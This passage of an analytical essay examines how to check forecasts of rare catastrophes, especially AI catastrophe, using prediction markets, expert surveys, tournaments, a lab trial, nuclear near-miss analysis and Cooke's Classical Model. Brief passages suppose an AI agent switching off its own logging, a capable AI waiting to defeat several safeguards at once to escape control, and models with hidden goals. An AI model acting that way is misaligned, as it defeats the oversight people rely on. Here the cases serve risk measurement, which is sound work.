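A market price can misstate an event's probability even if no trader has a mistaken belief, so it matters why bets on unlikely outcomes are overpriced.

Fees explain little of the losses on cheap contracts. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged 0.07P(1 − P) on a contract with price P, which is less than 7% of the price, while buyers of cheap contracts lost over 60%. Traders who posted offers, rather than accepting someone else's, paid no fee and still lost money on cheap contracts. Le found that calibration differed between subjects even though average fees were about the same. Cheap contracts also lost money in Polymarket markets that charged no fees.

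Locked-up money matters more, at least for distant events. In 2025 Polymarket had a market on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months a No contract cost about 96 cents. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that traders could be nearly certain of No and still leave the price there. A buyer of No would earn about 4.2%, but would have to leave the money on the exchange for most of a year. Traders who could earn as much elsewhere had no reason to push the price of Yes below 4 cents, however unlikely they thought the event was. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a Yes contract on an impossible event ten years away could trade at up to 32 cents for the same reason.

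Gebele and Matthes estimated this discount from contracts that stayed above 90 cents for at least a week and never sharply reversed. The longer a market had left to run, the further the prices of near-certain contracts were below the true frequencies. Correcting for the discount removed 48 to 88% of that trend, depending on how they estimated the discount. Exchanges can shrink the discount by paying interest on traders' deposits, as Kalshi does.

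But a delay of ten days or less costs a trader almost nothing, so locked-up money cannot explain the Kalshi losses. It also doesn't fully explain the losses on Polymarket. Some events there let traders use the same deposit to back several contracts, which should make it cheaper to correct high prices. Yet Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that cheap contracts lost more in those events than in others, although the two groups of events may differ in other ways.

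The remaining explanations are mistaken beliefs and a taste for gambling. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, found in 41.6 million Kalshi trades that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, which fits either explanation. If a fixed group of gamblers were responsible, they should bear most of the losses. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the 10% of accounts with the strongest habit of buying longshots lost 22% on the cheap contracts they bought the next month, compared with 20% for everyone else.

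Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree about probabilities and choose whether to post offers or accept them. Without any bias in beliefs, the model predicts that people who post offers make their best returns on cheap contracts, the opposite of what happened. To fit the data, they had to let the average belief drift from the true probability p towards 50%:

average belief = p + β(0.5 − p), with β around 0.09.

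The bias, which they call modest, is small for likely events but larger for rare ones: a true 40% becomes 40.9%, while a true 1% becomes 5.4%. The model infers beliefs from returns, so β could also reflect a taste for longshots. If β does reflect beliefs, it is the market evidence most relevant to expert surveys, since experts answering a questionnaire pay no fees and lock up no money.

### An expected count for AI catastrophes

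*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of AI forecasts large enough to pool. The forecasts come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's answers and reasons between rounds. Between September and November 2025, 272 AI experts judged 24 domains of risk, such as false information, power centralization, and weapons and cyberattacks. For each domain, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030.

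The experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm in 18 of the 24 domains, assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. The expected number of domains with a catastrophe is therefore at least 18 × 0.1 = 1.8, whether or not the domains are independent.

The chance of seeing no catastrophe depends heavily on whether the domains are independent. If they are, it is at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. But if one common cause could bring on either all 18 catastrophes or none, a 10% probability in each domain is compatible with a 90% chance of none. With the published figures, the chance of none can be at most 78.5%, because the experts gave a 21.5% probability to catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

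Suppose a sceptic gives each of the 18 domains a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, another forecaster gives each 10%, and no catastrophe occurs. If the domains are independent, this outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of (0.99/0.9)¹⁸, or 5.6. If they are perfectly correlated, the factor is only 1.1.

Some of the forecasts are dependent because their categories overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so a single attack might be counted twice.

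"Catastrophic" also covers much more than mass death. A domain qualifies if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. The financial threshold is about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could therefore count as a success for the forecasts without being evidence about extinction. Someone would also have to decide how much of each loss AI had caused, and whether democracy had collapsed.

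The percentages are averages across experts, so a few very high answers can pull them up. If nine experts say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8%. An average of 10% or more therefore doesn't mean that most experts gave 10% or more. The extinction tournament's figures, by contrast, are medians, which a few high answers barely affect. Each expert on the panel also rated only the domains they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each domain. The expected count of 1.8 is a figure for the panel as a whole, and perhaps no single member would endorse it.

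The forecasts are conditional on governments taking no new measures, so nobody can score them as stated if governments do. The experts also gave probabilities that assumed practical, cost-effective measures. These stayed at 11 or 12% in five domains and fell below 5% in none, so the expected count across all 24 is still at least 1.5. But the survey didn't specify the measures, so each expert had to imagine them.

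### From a pool to a single forecast

A well-designed pool could still provide evidence about how people who forecast AI catastrophes habitually judge small probabilities. If a group of AI experts gave 1 to 5% to several hundred unrelated events, and the events happened about as often as predicted, that would count against the suspicion that these experts exaggerate every small probability. If only a tenth as many happened as predicted, we would have a reason to distrust their small probabilities in general.

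Using a pooled record to correct a single forecast requires deciding which past questions the forecast resembles. The AI experts' median for extinction was 3%. If their errors resembled those in political markets a few days before closing, Le's slope of 1.83 would turn the 3% into 0.17%, less than half the superforecasters' figure. If they resembled those in weather markets in the last hour, the slope of 0.69 would turn it into 8.3%. Both corrections apply Le's results below the 5-cent limit, but choosing between them is the larger problem, because no market has settled a question much like human extinction.

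## Does accuracy on nearer and commoner events carry over to catastrophes?

Forecasts of proxy events can be scored because the events happen soon enough or often enough, but good proxies for extinction are hard to find. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes".

The outcome of a proxy can change our view of the danger itself. If AI systems master competition mathematics years earlier than expected, dangerous abilities may arrive early too. The outcome can also change our view of the forecasters, because those who predicted it may be better at judging catastrophes. How much better depends on r, the correlation across forecasters between accuracy on the proxy and accuracy on the target event. Someone two standard deviations above average on the proxy, which is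 roughly the top 2%, should be about 2r standard deviations above average on the target. That puts them in about the top 6% if r is 0.8, but only the top 34% if r is 0.2.

Nobody can measure r for human extinction. Researchers can only study how accuracy carries over between events whose outcomes they know, and accuracy often depends on the subject. *The knowability of the future*, an analysis of about one million resolved prediction-market contracts, found that prices were well calibrated overall. But it also found systematic errors in some highly consequential areas, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). Anyone who applied Le's results for Kalshi's weather markets to its political markets would badly misread the prices.

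### The extinction tournament's early results

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wanted to learn whether people who forecast short-range questions well hold particular views about extinction. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists, were given 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in four stages and gave participants incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made others' forecasts more accurate.

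By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
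| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. How strongly this favours the experts depends on how far the four outcomes share a cause. If the outcomes are independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 for the experts. If all four reflect a single event, the rapid improvement of language models, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is probably nearer 3 to 1, since the same few models set the records on many benchmarks.

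The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, so it is not clear that their more accurate forecasts about AI came from understanding it better.

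Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend, did better than the typical participant. They did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change algorithm, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

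### What a near-zero correlation can show

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so the more accurate participants gave risk estimates about as high as everyone else's.

With 169 people, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.15, so the result seems to rule out a strong relationship between *measured* accuracy and views on risk. It is much weaker evidence about skill, for two reasons.

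The participants had a narrow range of skill because the organizers recruited proven forecasters and specialists. Suppose the correlation between forecasting skill and some view about extinction is 0.4 in the population. If skill varies half as much among the participants as in the population, the correlation among them falls to about 0.21.

Accuracy on 38 questions also depends a lot on luck, particularly when one surprise decides several questions at once. If lasting skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores, measurement error multiplies the correlation by √0.25, which takes it from 0.21 to 0.11. A correlation that small would look just like the institute's result. (The "half" and the "quarter" are assumptions, since the true figures are unknown.)

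Opposite effects could also have cancelled out. Expecting nothing dramatic to happen improved participants' scores on questions about unlikely events but lowered their scores on the AI questions. If people with that expectation also give low estimates of extinction risk, sceptics would look more accurate on the first set of questions and less accurate on the second.

The tournament's results don't support two common arguments, that the experts' 3% is the product of poor forecasting and that the superforecasters' 0.38% is the product of ignorance about AI. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

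### Forecasts scored after 25 years

Three years is a short time compared with 78, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts over periods of up to 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged which borders would change. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

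Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, and almost all of the specialists' advantage came from discrimination, meaning that they were better at picking out the countries that went on to test weapons, such as Pakistan and North Korea. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else (0.097 against 0.092), and accuracy declined with time about 2.5 times as fast as it did for proliferation. Expertise can therefore stay useful for 25 years in one subject and provide no advantage in a closely related one.

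These events were uncommon but not very rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions resolved positively. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if a probability seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so 0.38% and 3% would both have been recorded as zero. Of their answers, 65% were zero.

The 1997 group of 34 also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat:

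| Within | Proliferation experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The experts had the better record on proliferation, and their lower estimates for the first 25 years also scored better, since no nuclear war occurred. This record might justify trusting them more about 2047 and 2097, but using it as a proxy doesn't help, because the two groups gave nearly the same answers for those dates.

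The experts' better scores on nuclear war also depend entirely on the absence of a war. The experts' average logarithmic penalty was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the penalties would have been 3.21 and 2.63, reversing the ranking.

### Predicting a laboratory trial

An experiment can provide a proxy much closer to a particular catastrophe. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomized trial in 2025 to test whether language models help novices with laboratory work relevant to making a virus. The 153 participants had eight weeks to complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards.

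In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before the results were known, how many novices would complete all three tasks.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
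| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were between those of the other two groups. All three groups expected language models to help, but the trial found no significant difference between its two arms. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one arm and four in the other, so the trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit. Even so, four successes among 77 people give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 13%, which excludes all the median forecasts for that arm.

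Superforecasters came closest, and virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, did worst. Perhaps people who have done these procedures for years forget how hard they are for a beginner. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, and the order held in only a little over 75% of the simulations in which Parry and colleagues resampled the forecasters.

They also asked how likely it was that an outbreak caused by humans in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median was 0.18%. As in the tournament, accuracy in predicting the trial was only weakly related to views about the danger.

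Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Most had greatly overestimated how much AI would help, yet they changed their estimates of the outbreak risk only a little. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the most accurate forecasters.

That may be reasonable. The estimate covered accidents and skilled attackers as well as novices using chatbots, and by 2028 people will have better models than those in the trial. The forecasters had also seen each other's answers by then, so the trial may not account for all of the change. (Parry and colleagues also collected conditional forecasts for future trials.)

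### More recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters overestimated how useful AI would be in the laboratory but underestimated its scores on benchmarks. Has either error persisted?

The Forecasting Research Institute now tests forecasts of AI much more often. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make forecasts every month. The institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions.

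In a late 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on a coding benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median forecast, but a commenter pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved three between them.

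The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a similar miss. Experts forecast the length of software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by December. In May, while the survey was still open, a new model reached 3.1 hours.

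Forecasters outside the panel have predicted benchmark results more accurately than the panel did. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts about 2025 by 421 people, mostly followers of a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

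| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

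Disagreement about the long run again had almost no connection with short-run accuracy when Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, though not significantly so. This comparison doesn't show that people who worry about AI forecast it better.

The record on biological risk is harder to interpret. The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Under the company's rules, a model qualifies for the higher rating if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a weapon. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated this kind of help, but the laboratory trial suggests that they overestimated it. The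 trial measured what laboratory work complete novices could do in eight weeks, whereas OpenAI's rating is its own judgment about what its newest models make possible. An assessor who used only one of these proxies could therefore reach a different conclusion about the direction of the forecasters' bias than an assessor who used only the other.

By October 2026 the underestimates of AI capabilities had become much larger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most forecasters did, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected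 AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million prize each. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

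Todd's explanation of his own errors suggests that many of these misses have the same cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. A forecaster who made that mistake would have underestimated mathematics, coding and revenue, so a dozen misses of this kind may be only slightly more informative than one.

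AI forecasting systems raise the same problem of transfer. Alexander writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but researchers still need to learn how quickly this success declines on other types of question. One exception he discusses is forecasting AI progress, even though it should be easier than forecasting extinction because there is ample data and outcomes are frequent.

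### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

Since superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, it is natural to think that they underestimate the risk of extinction too. A simple calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Assume that AI can cause extinction only if AGI exists. The probability of extinction by 2100 is then

P(AGI by 2100) × P(extinction by 2100, given AGI by then).

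In the 2026 panel survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the superforecasters behind the 0.38% had held the same view, their second factor, the risk given AGI, would have been 0.475%. Evidence of rapid AI progress could raise the first factor, the chance of AGI, to 100% at most. Their overall risk would then be 0.475%, still far below the experts' 3%. Even if they had thought AGI only 20% likely, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate to only 1.9%. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens once AGI exists, and benchmark scores are weak evidence about that.

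Speed could also affect the second factor. If AGI arrives in 2030 instead of 2070, researchers have 40 fewer years to learn how to control it, and the world spends 40 more years exposed to the danger. Someone who thinks these effects matter a lot should raise the estimate by more than the calculated amount. But how much they matter is a judgment about causes, which a record on benchmarks doesn't test.

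The panel's answers show that people can expect AI to matter more without expecting it to do more harm. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-level scale, where 8 corresponds to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts raised theirs about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06. Yet 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Todd likewise found that most forecasters had been wrong about the technology but right to expect little effect on employment and economic output so far.

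### Near misses

Unlike AI benchmarks, which measure capability, near misses provide evidence about whether things go wrong. They are much more common than disasters and share some of the same causes, but it is hard to judge how close each one came to disaster.

Among Tetlock's forecasters from 1997, those who considered nuclear deterrence fragile counted more occasions on which the Cold War almost became a nuclear war (a correlation of 0.79) and gave higher probabilities of future nuclear war. They may have learned from the near misses. But someone who already believes that deterrence is fragile will also be quicker to see an incident as a near miss, and then the count adds no independent evidence.

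Nuclear regulators reduce this problem by calculating how close each incident came to damaging the reactor core. Nuclear plants in the US must report certain failures to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has analysed "accident sequence precursors" since 1979. For each incident, analysts use a model of the plant in which the same things have failed to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too, leading to core damage.

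Suppose, for example, that a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The plant has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 50, and if both fail, the operators have a 90% chance of restoring power before the fuel overheats. If the failures are independent, the probability of core damage is

1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1 in 25,000.

If one generator was already broken when the storm hit, the probability is 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 500. The core survives in both cases, but the second incident counts as 50 times more serious. The commission treats an incident as a precursor if the probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

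Analysts can then add up these probabilities. If 1,000 years of reactor operation produce 40 precursors with an average probability of 1 in 4,000, the expected number of core-damage accidents is 0.01, or one per 100,000 reactor-years. Under the rule of three, 1,000 reactor-years without an accident would show only that the rate is probably below one per 333 reactor-years. The precursor estimate is 300 times lower than that limit because it adds information about how often each safeguard fails. Engineers can collect this information without an accident, for example by starting a backup generator hundreds of times and counting the failures.

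The estimate's accuracy depends on the model, and the most dangerous mistake is to treat failures as independent when they aren't. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami knocked out nearly all of the backup generators. People also have to act on incident reports. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators noticed in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators didn't realize it for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

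AI incident reports would need to contain much more than a description of what went wrong to support similar calculations. If a company reports that an AI agent tried to switch off its own logging, an analyst would need to know how many comparable tasks the company's agents had performed, which safeguard stopped the attempt, and which others could have stopped it if that one had failed. Every company would have to report the same kinds of incident, or the company that reported most openly would look the most dangerous. Someone would also have to measure how often each remaining safeguard fails, and repeat the measurements regularly, because developers replace their models far more often than utilities replace reactors.

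Assuming that safeguards fail independently is an even bigger problem for AI than for reactors, because a capable AI system trying to escape control might wait until it could defeat several safeguards at once. Such a system might cause no reported near misses, so their absence would be weak evidence of safety.

Nuclear analysts also have a well-defined endpoint. They estimate the probability of core damage, a physical state that engineers understand, and leave the number of deaths to separate models. AI researchers could choose a similar intermediate event, such as an AI system running for a day outside its developer's control, and use near misses to estimate how often it will happen. To estimate the probability of extinction, they would still need to judge what such a system would do next and whether people could stop it, and reports of near misses would contain no data on either.

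## What do test questions with known answers reveal?

Short-range forecasts and near misses provide evidence only once something has happened. Seed questions, which test experts on facts from their own field, provide it sooner because the assessor already knows the answers or soon will. The best-known method for using them is the Classical Model, which the risk researcher Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book. Analysts have since used it to combine expert judgments on volcanic hazards, food-borne disease and melting ice sheets, where the available data are inconclusive.

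### How the Classical Model scores experts

The analyst writes roughly ten seed questions, each with a quantity as its answer, such as last year's reported cases of a disease in one country. For each question, the expert states three quantiles: a value the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a value it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain the true value 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

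The analyst then counts how many true values fell in each bin. If n is the count in a bin and e is the count that good calibration would lead us to expect, the size of the mismatch is

T = 2 Σ n ln(n/e),

where empty bins add nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means a close match, and a score near 0 means that the expert's quantiles are probably wrong.

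Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions, where p is each bin's intended probability and r is the fraction of this interval the bin covers. It rises as the quantiles get closer together.

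An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' distributions for the target questions.

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions whose true answers, in percent, are 35, 40, 46, 47, 49, 52, 54, 60, 65 and 75. To keep the arithmetic short, each expert gives the same quantiles for every question.

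| Expert's ranges | Quantiles | True values in each bin | T | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 30, 50, 70 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 90% |
| Narrow | 45, 50, 55 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 10.62 | 0.014 | 1.60 | 7% |
| Wide | 15, 50, 85 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 3% |

The expected counts are 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5. For the medium expert, T is therefore 2 × [5 ln(5/4.5) + 4 ln(4/4.5) + ln(1/0.5)], or 1.50. The narrow expert's ranges missed five of the ten true values, when one miss was expected, and a cut-off of 0.05 would exclude this expert. The wide expert's ranges contained all ten true values but provided almost no information.

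Information scores differ much more here than in real panels. Cooke (2022) writes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* that information scores typically vary by a factor of less than three within a panel, while calibration scores vary by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore largely determines the weights, as Cooke intended.

Cooke acknowledges that ten questions can reveal only large differences in calibration. An expert whose 90% ranges missed four of ten true values, two on each side, would score 0.10 if the other six were split evenly around the expert's medians, and so pass a cut-off of 0.05. The test is even less informative about small probabilities. A common rule of thumb for this kind of test is to have at least five expected observations in each bin, though analysts often relax this to one. To test a bin with a probability of 0.38%, the superforecasters'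 median for extinction by AI, an analyst would need 263 seed questions under the relaxed rule and 1,316 under the stricter one.

### Validation on professional studies

Experts often do badly on these tests. Fewer than a third of the experts in 33 professional studies between 2006 and March 2015 were statistically accurate (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). Such results are the main argument for testing experts before relying on them.

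Weighting the experts by their scores seems to help, but how much depends on the test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. On the seed questions used to set the weights, performance weights had the better combined score (calibration times information) in all but one study. Their score was typically 3.4 times as high.

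That comparison favours performance weights because they were chosen to suit the same questions. Colson and Cooke therefore also set the weights with some of the seed questions and scored the result on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only one time in 1,000 if the two methods were equally good. The typical advantage shrank to a factor of 1.4.

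On the held-back questions, the calibration score for performance weights was only about 75% of the score for equal weights. Performance weights still did better overall because their distributions were about twice as informative. Colson and Cooke consider the calibration gap small, since scores within one panel often differ by a factor of 10,000. But an assessor who cared only about calibration would have done slightly better by weighting all experts equally.

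Cooke also tested whether experts differ in skill or some were just lucky. For each of 58 studies, he shuffled the answers among the experts 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, the real panels would look like the shuffled ones, but the real experts differed by more than shuffling usually produced. He estimates that between a fifth and a quarter of the studies might still be consistent with luck. So an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on others from the same study. It is much harder to check whether that skill transfers to the target questions, because their answers seldom become known.

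### Objections and replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to test performance weights on questions that played no part in setting them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the combination on the removed question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other researchers extended this to 40 studies and again found no significant difference.

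Cooke replies that removing questions one at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, so the combination gives tails only a 32% chance. It is then scored on the tail that was removed. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes the combination look about 100 times worse than it is. Colson and Cooke's later method reduces this bias by holding back several questions at once.

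Critics have also objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Cooke replies that rules which score one question at a time reward honesty rather than quality. An expert who gives every toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same Brier score after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that the forecasts were badly wrong. But comparing experts' Brier scores does reveal the error, since an expert who had said 90% would have scored far better on the 100 heads.

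Under the Classical Model with the cut-off in place, experts maximize their expected weight by stating their true beliefs, but only in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows. The proof also assumes that experts regard the questions as independent, and a study with ten related questions meets neither condition.

### Seed questions with a shared cause

Independence matters even more for the score itself. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, October 2026) shows how the standard score can mislead when the answers to seed questions share a common cause. Analysts often ask about the same indicator in several regions or successive years. If a recession makes unemployment unexpectedly high in eight countries, all eight true values may land above the experts' medians. A perfectly calibrated expert can then get a very poor score because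 of one surprise.

The chi-squared distribution assumes that eight such surprises would be independent, so the standard score overstates the evidence against every expert on the panel. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. Some of the experts who failed in the 33 studies may therefore be better calibrated than they appeared.

A simple correction is to replace the number of seed questions with their effective sample size. If the ten questions in the example carried as much information as five independent ones, each T would be half as large. With the same answers and true values, the narrow expert's calibration score would rise from 0.014 to 0.15 and their weight from 7% to 40%. The medium expert's weight would fall from 90% to 58%.

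Real panels may be affected as well. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seed questions in each of three studies (one on political violence, one on terrorism and conflict, and one on oil markets and economic growth) were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones. When the effective number of questions was assumed to be between half and four-fifths of the actual number, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29 to 44% of 45 published studies. The correction depends on assumptions about which questions are related and how strongly, and changing those assumptions can change the conclusions about individual experts.

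Adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them gives no more information than about 15 independent questions.

### Seed questions for AI catastrophe

Benchmark scores are the easiest seed questions to write about AI, but they mostly test whether an expert can predict capabilities. To test judgment about loss of control, an assessor would need questions about whether safeguards work. For example:

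- In a company's unpublished evaluation, in what percentage of 1,000 runs did the model try to get around a restriction?
- One team trained 50 models to pursue a hidden goal. How many did a second team identify?
- How many serious incidents will AI companies report to a regulator next quarter?

Answers to the first two could exist before the experts see the questions, so results would be available the same day. An assessor could ask for the usual three quantiles and apply the Classical Model unchanged.

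Finding suitable experts could be hard, because the people who know most about these experiments may have run them or heard the results from colleagues. Their answers would then reflect knowledge of the results rather than judgment. A company would have to withhold results until the experts had answered. Someone outside the company should choose which results to use, because the company could otherwise pick experiments that made its preferred experts look good.

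The questions' outcomes would also share causes, since one change in how developers train models could affect ten evaluations at once. Assessors could reduce this problem by asking about regulators' responses and human error as well as evaluations of different companies' models, although the first two may lie outside an AI expert's field.

A bigger limitation is that seed questions in the Classical Model ask for quantities, whereas human extinction is a single yes-or-no event. Good scores would make us more confident in an expert's understanding of today's safeguards, but not in their judgment about far more capable systems.

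### Worlds that assessors can replay

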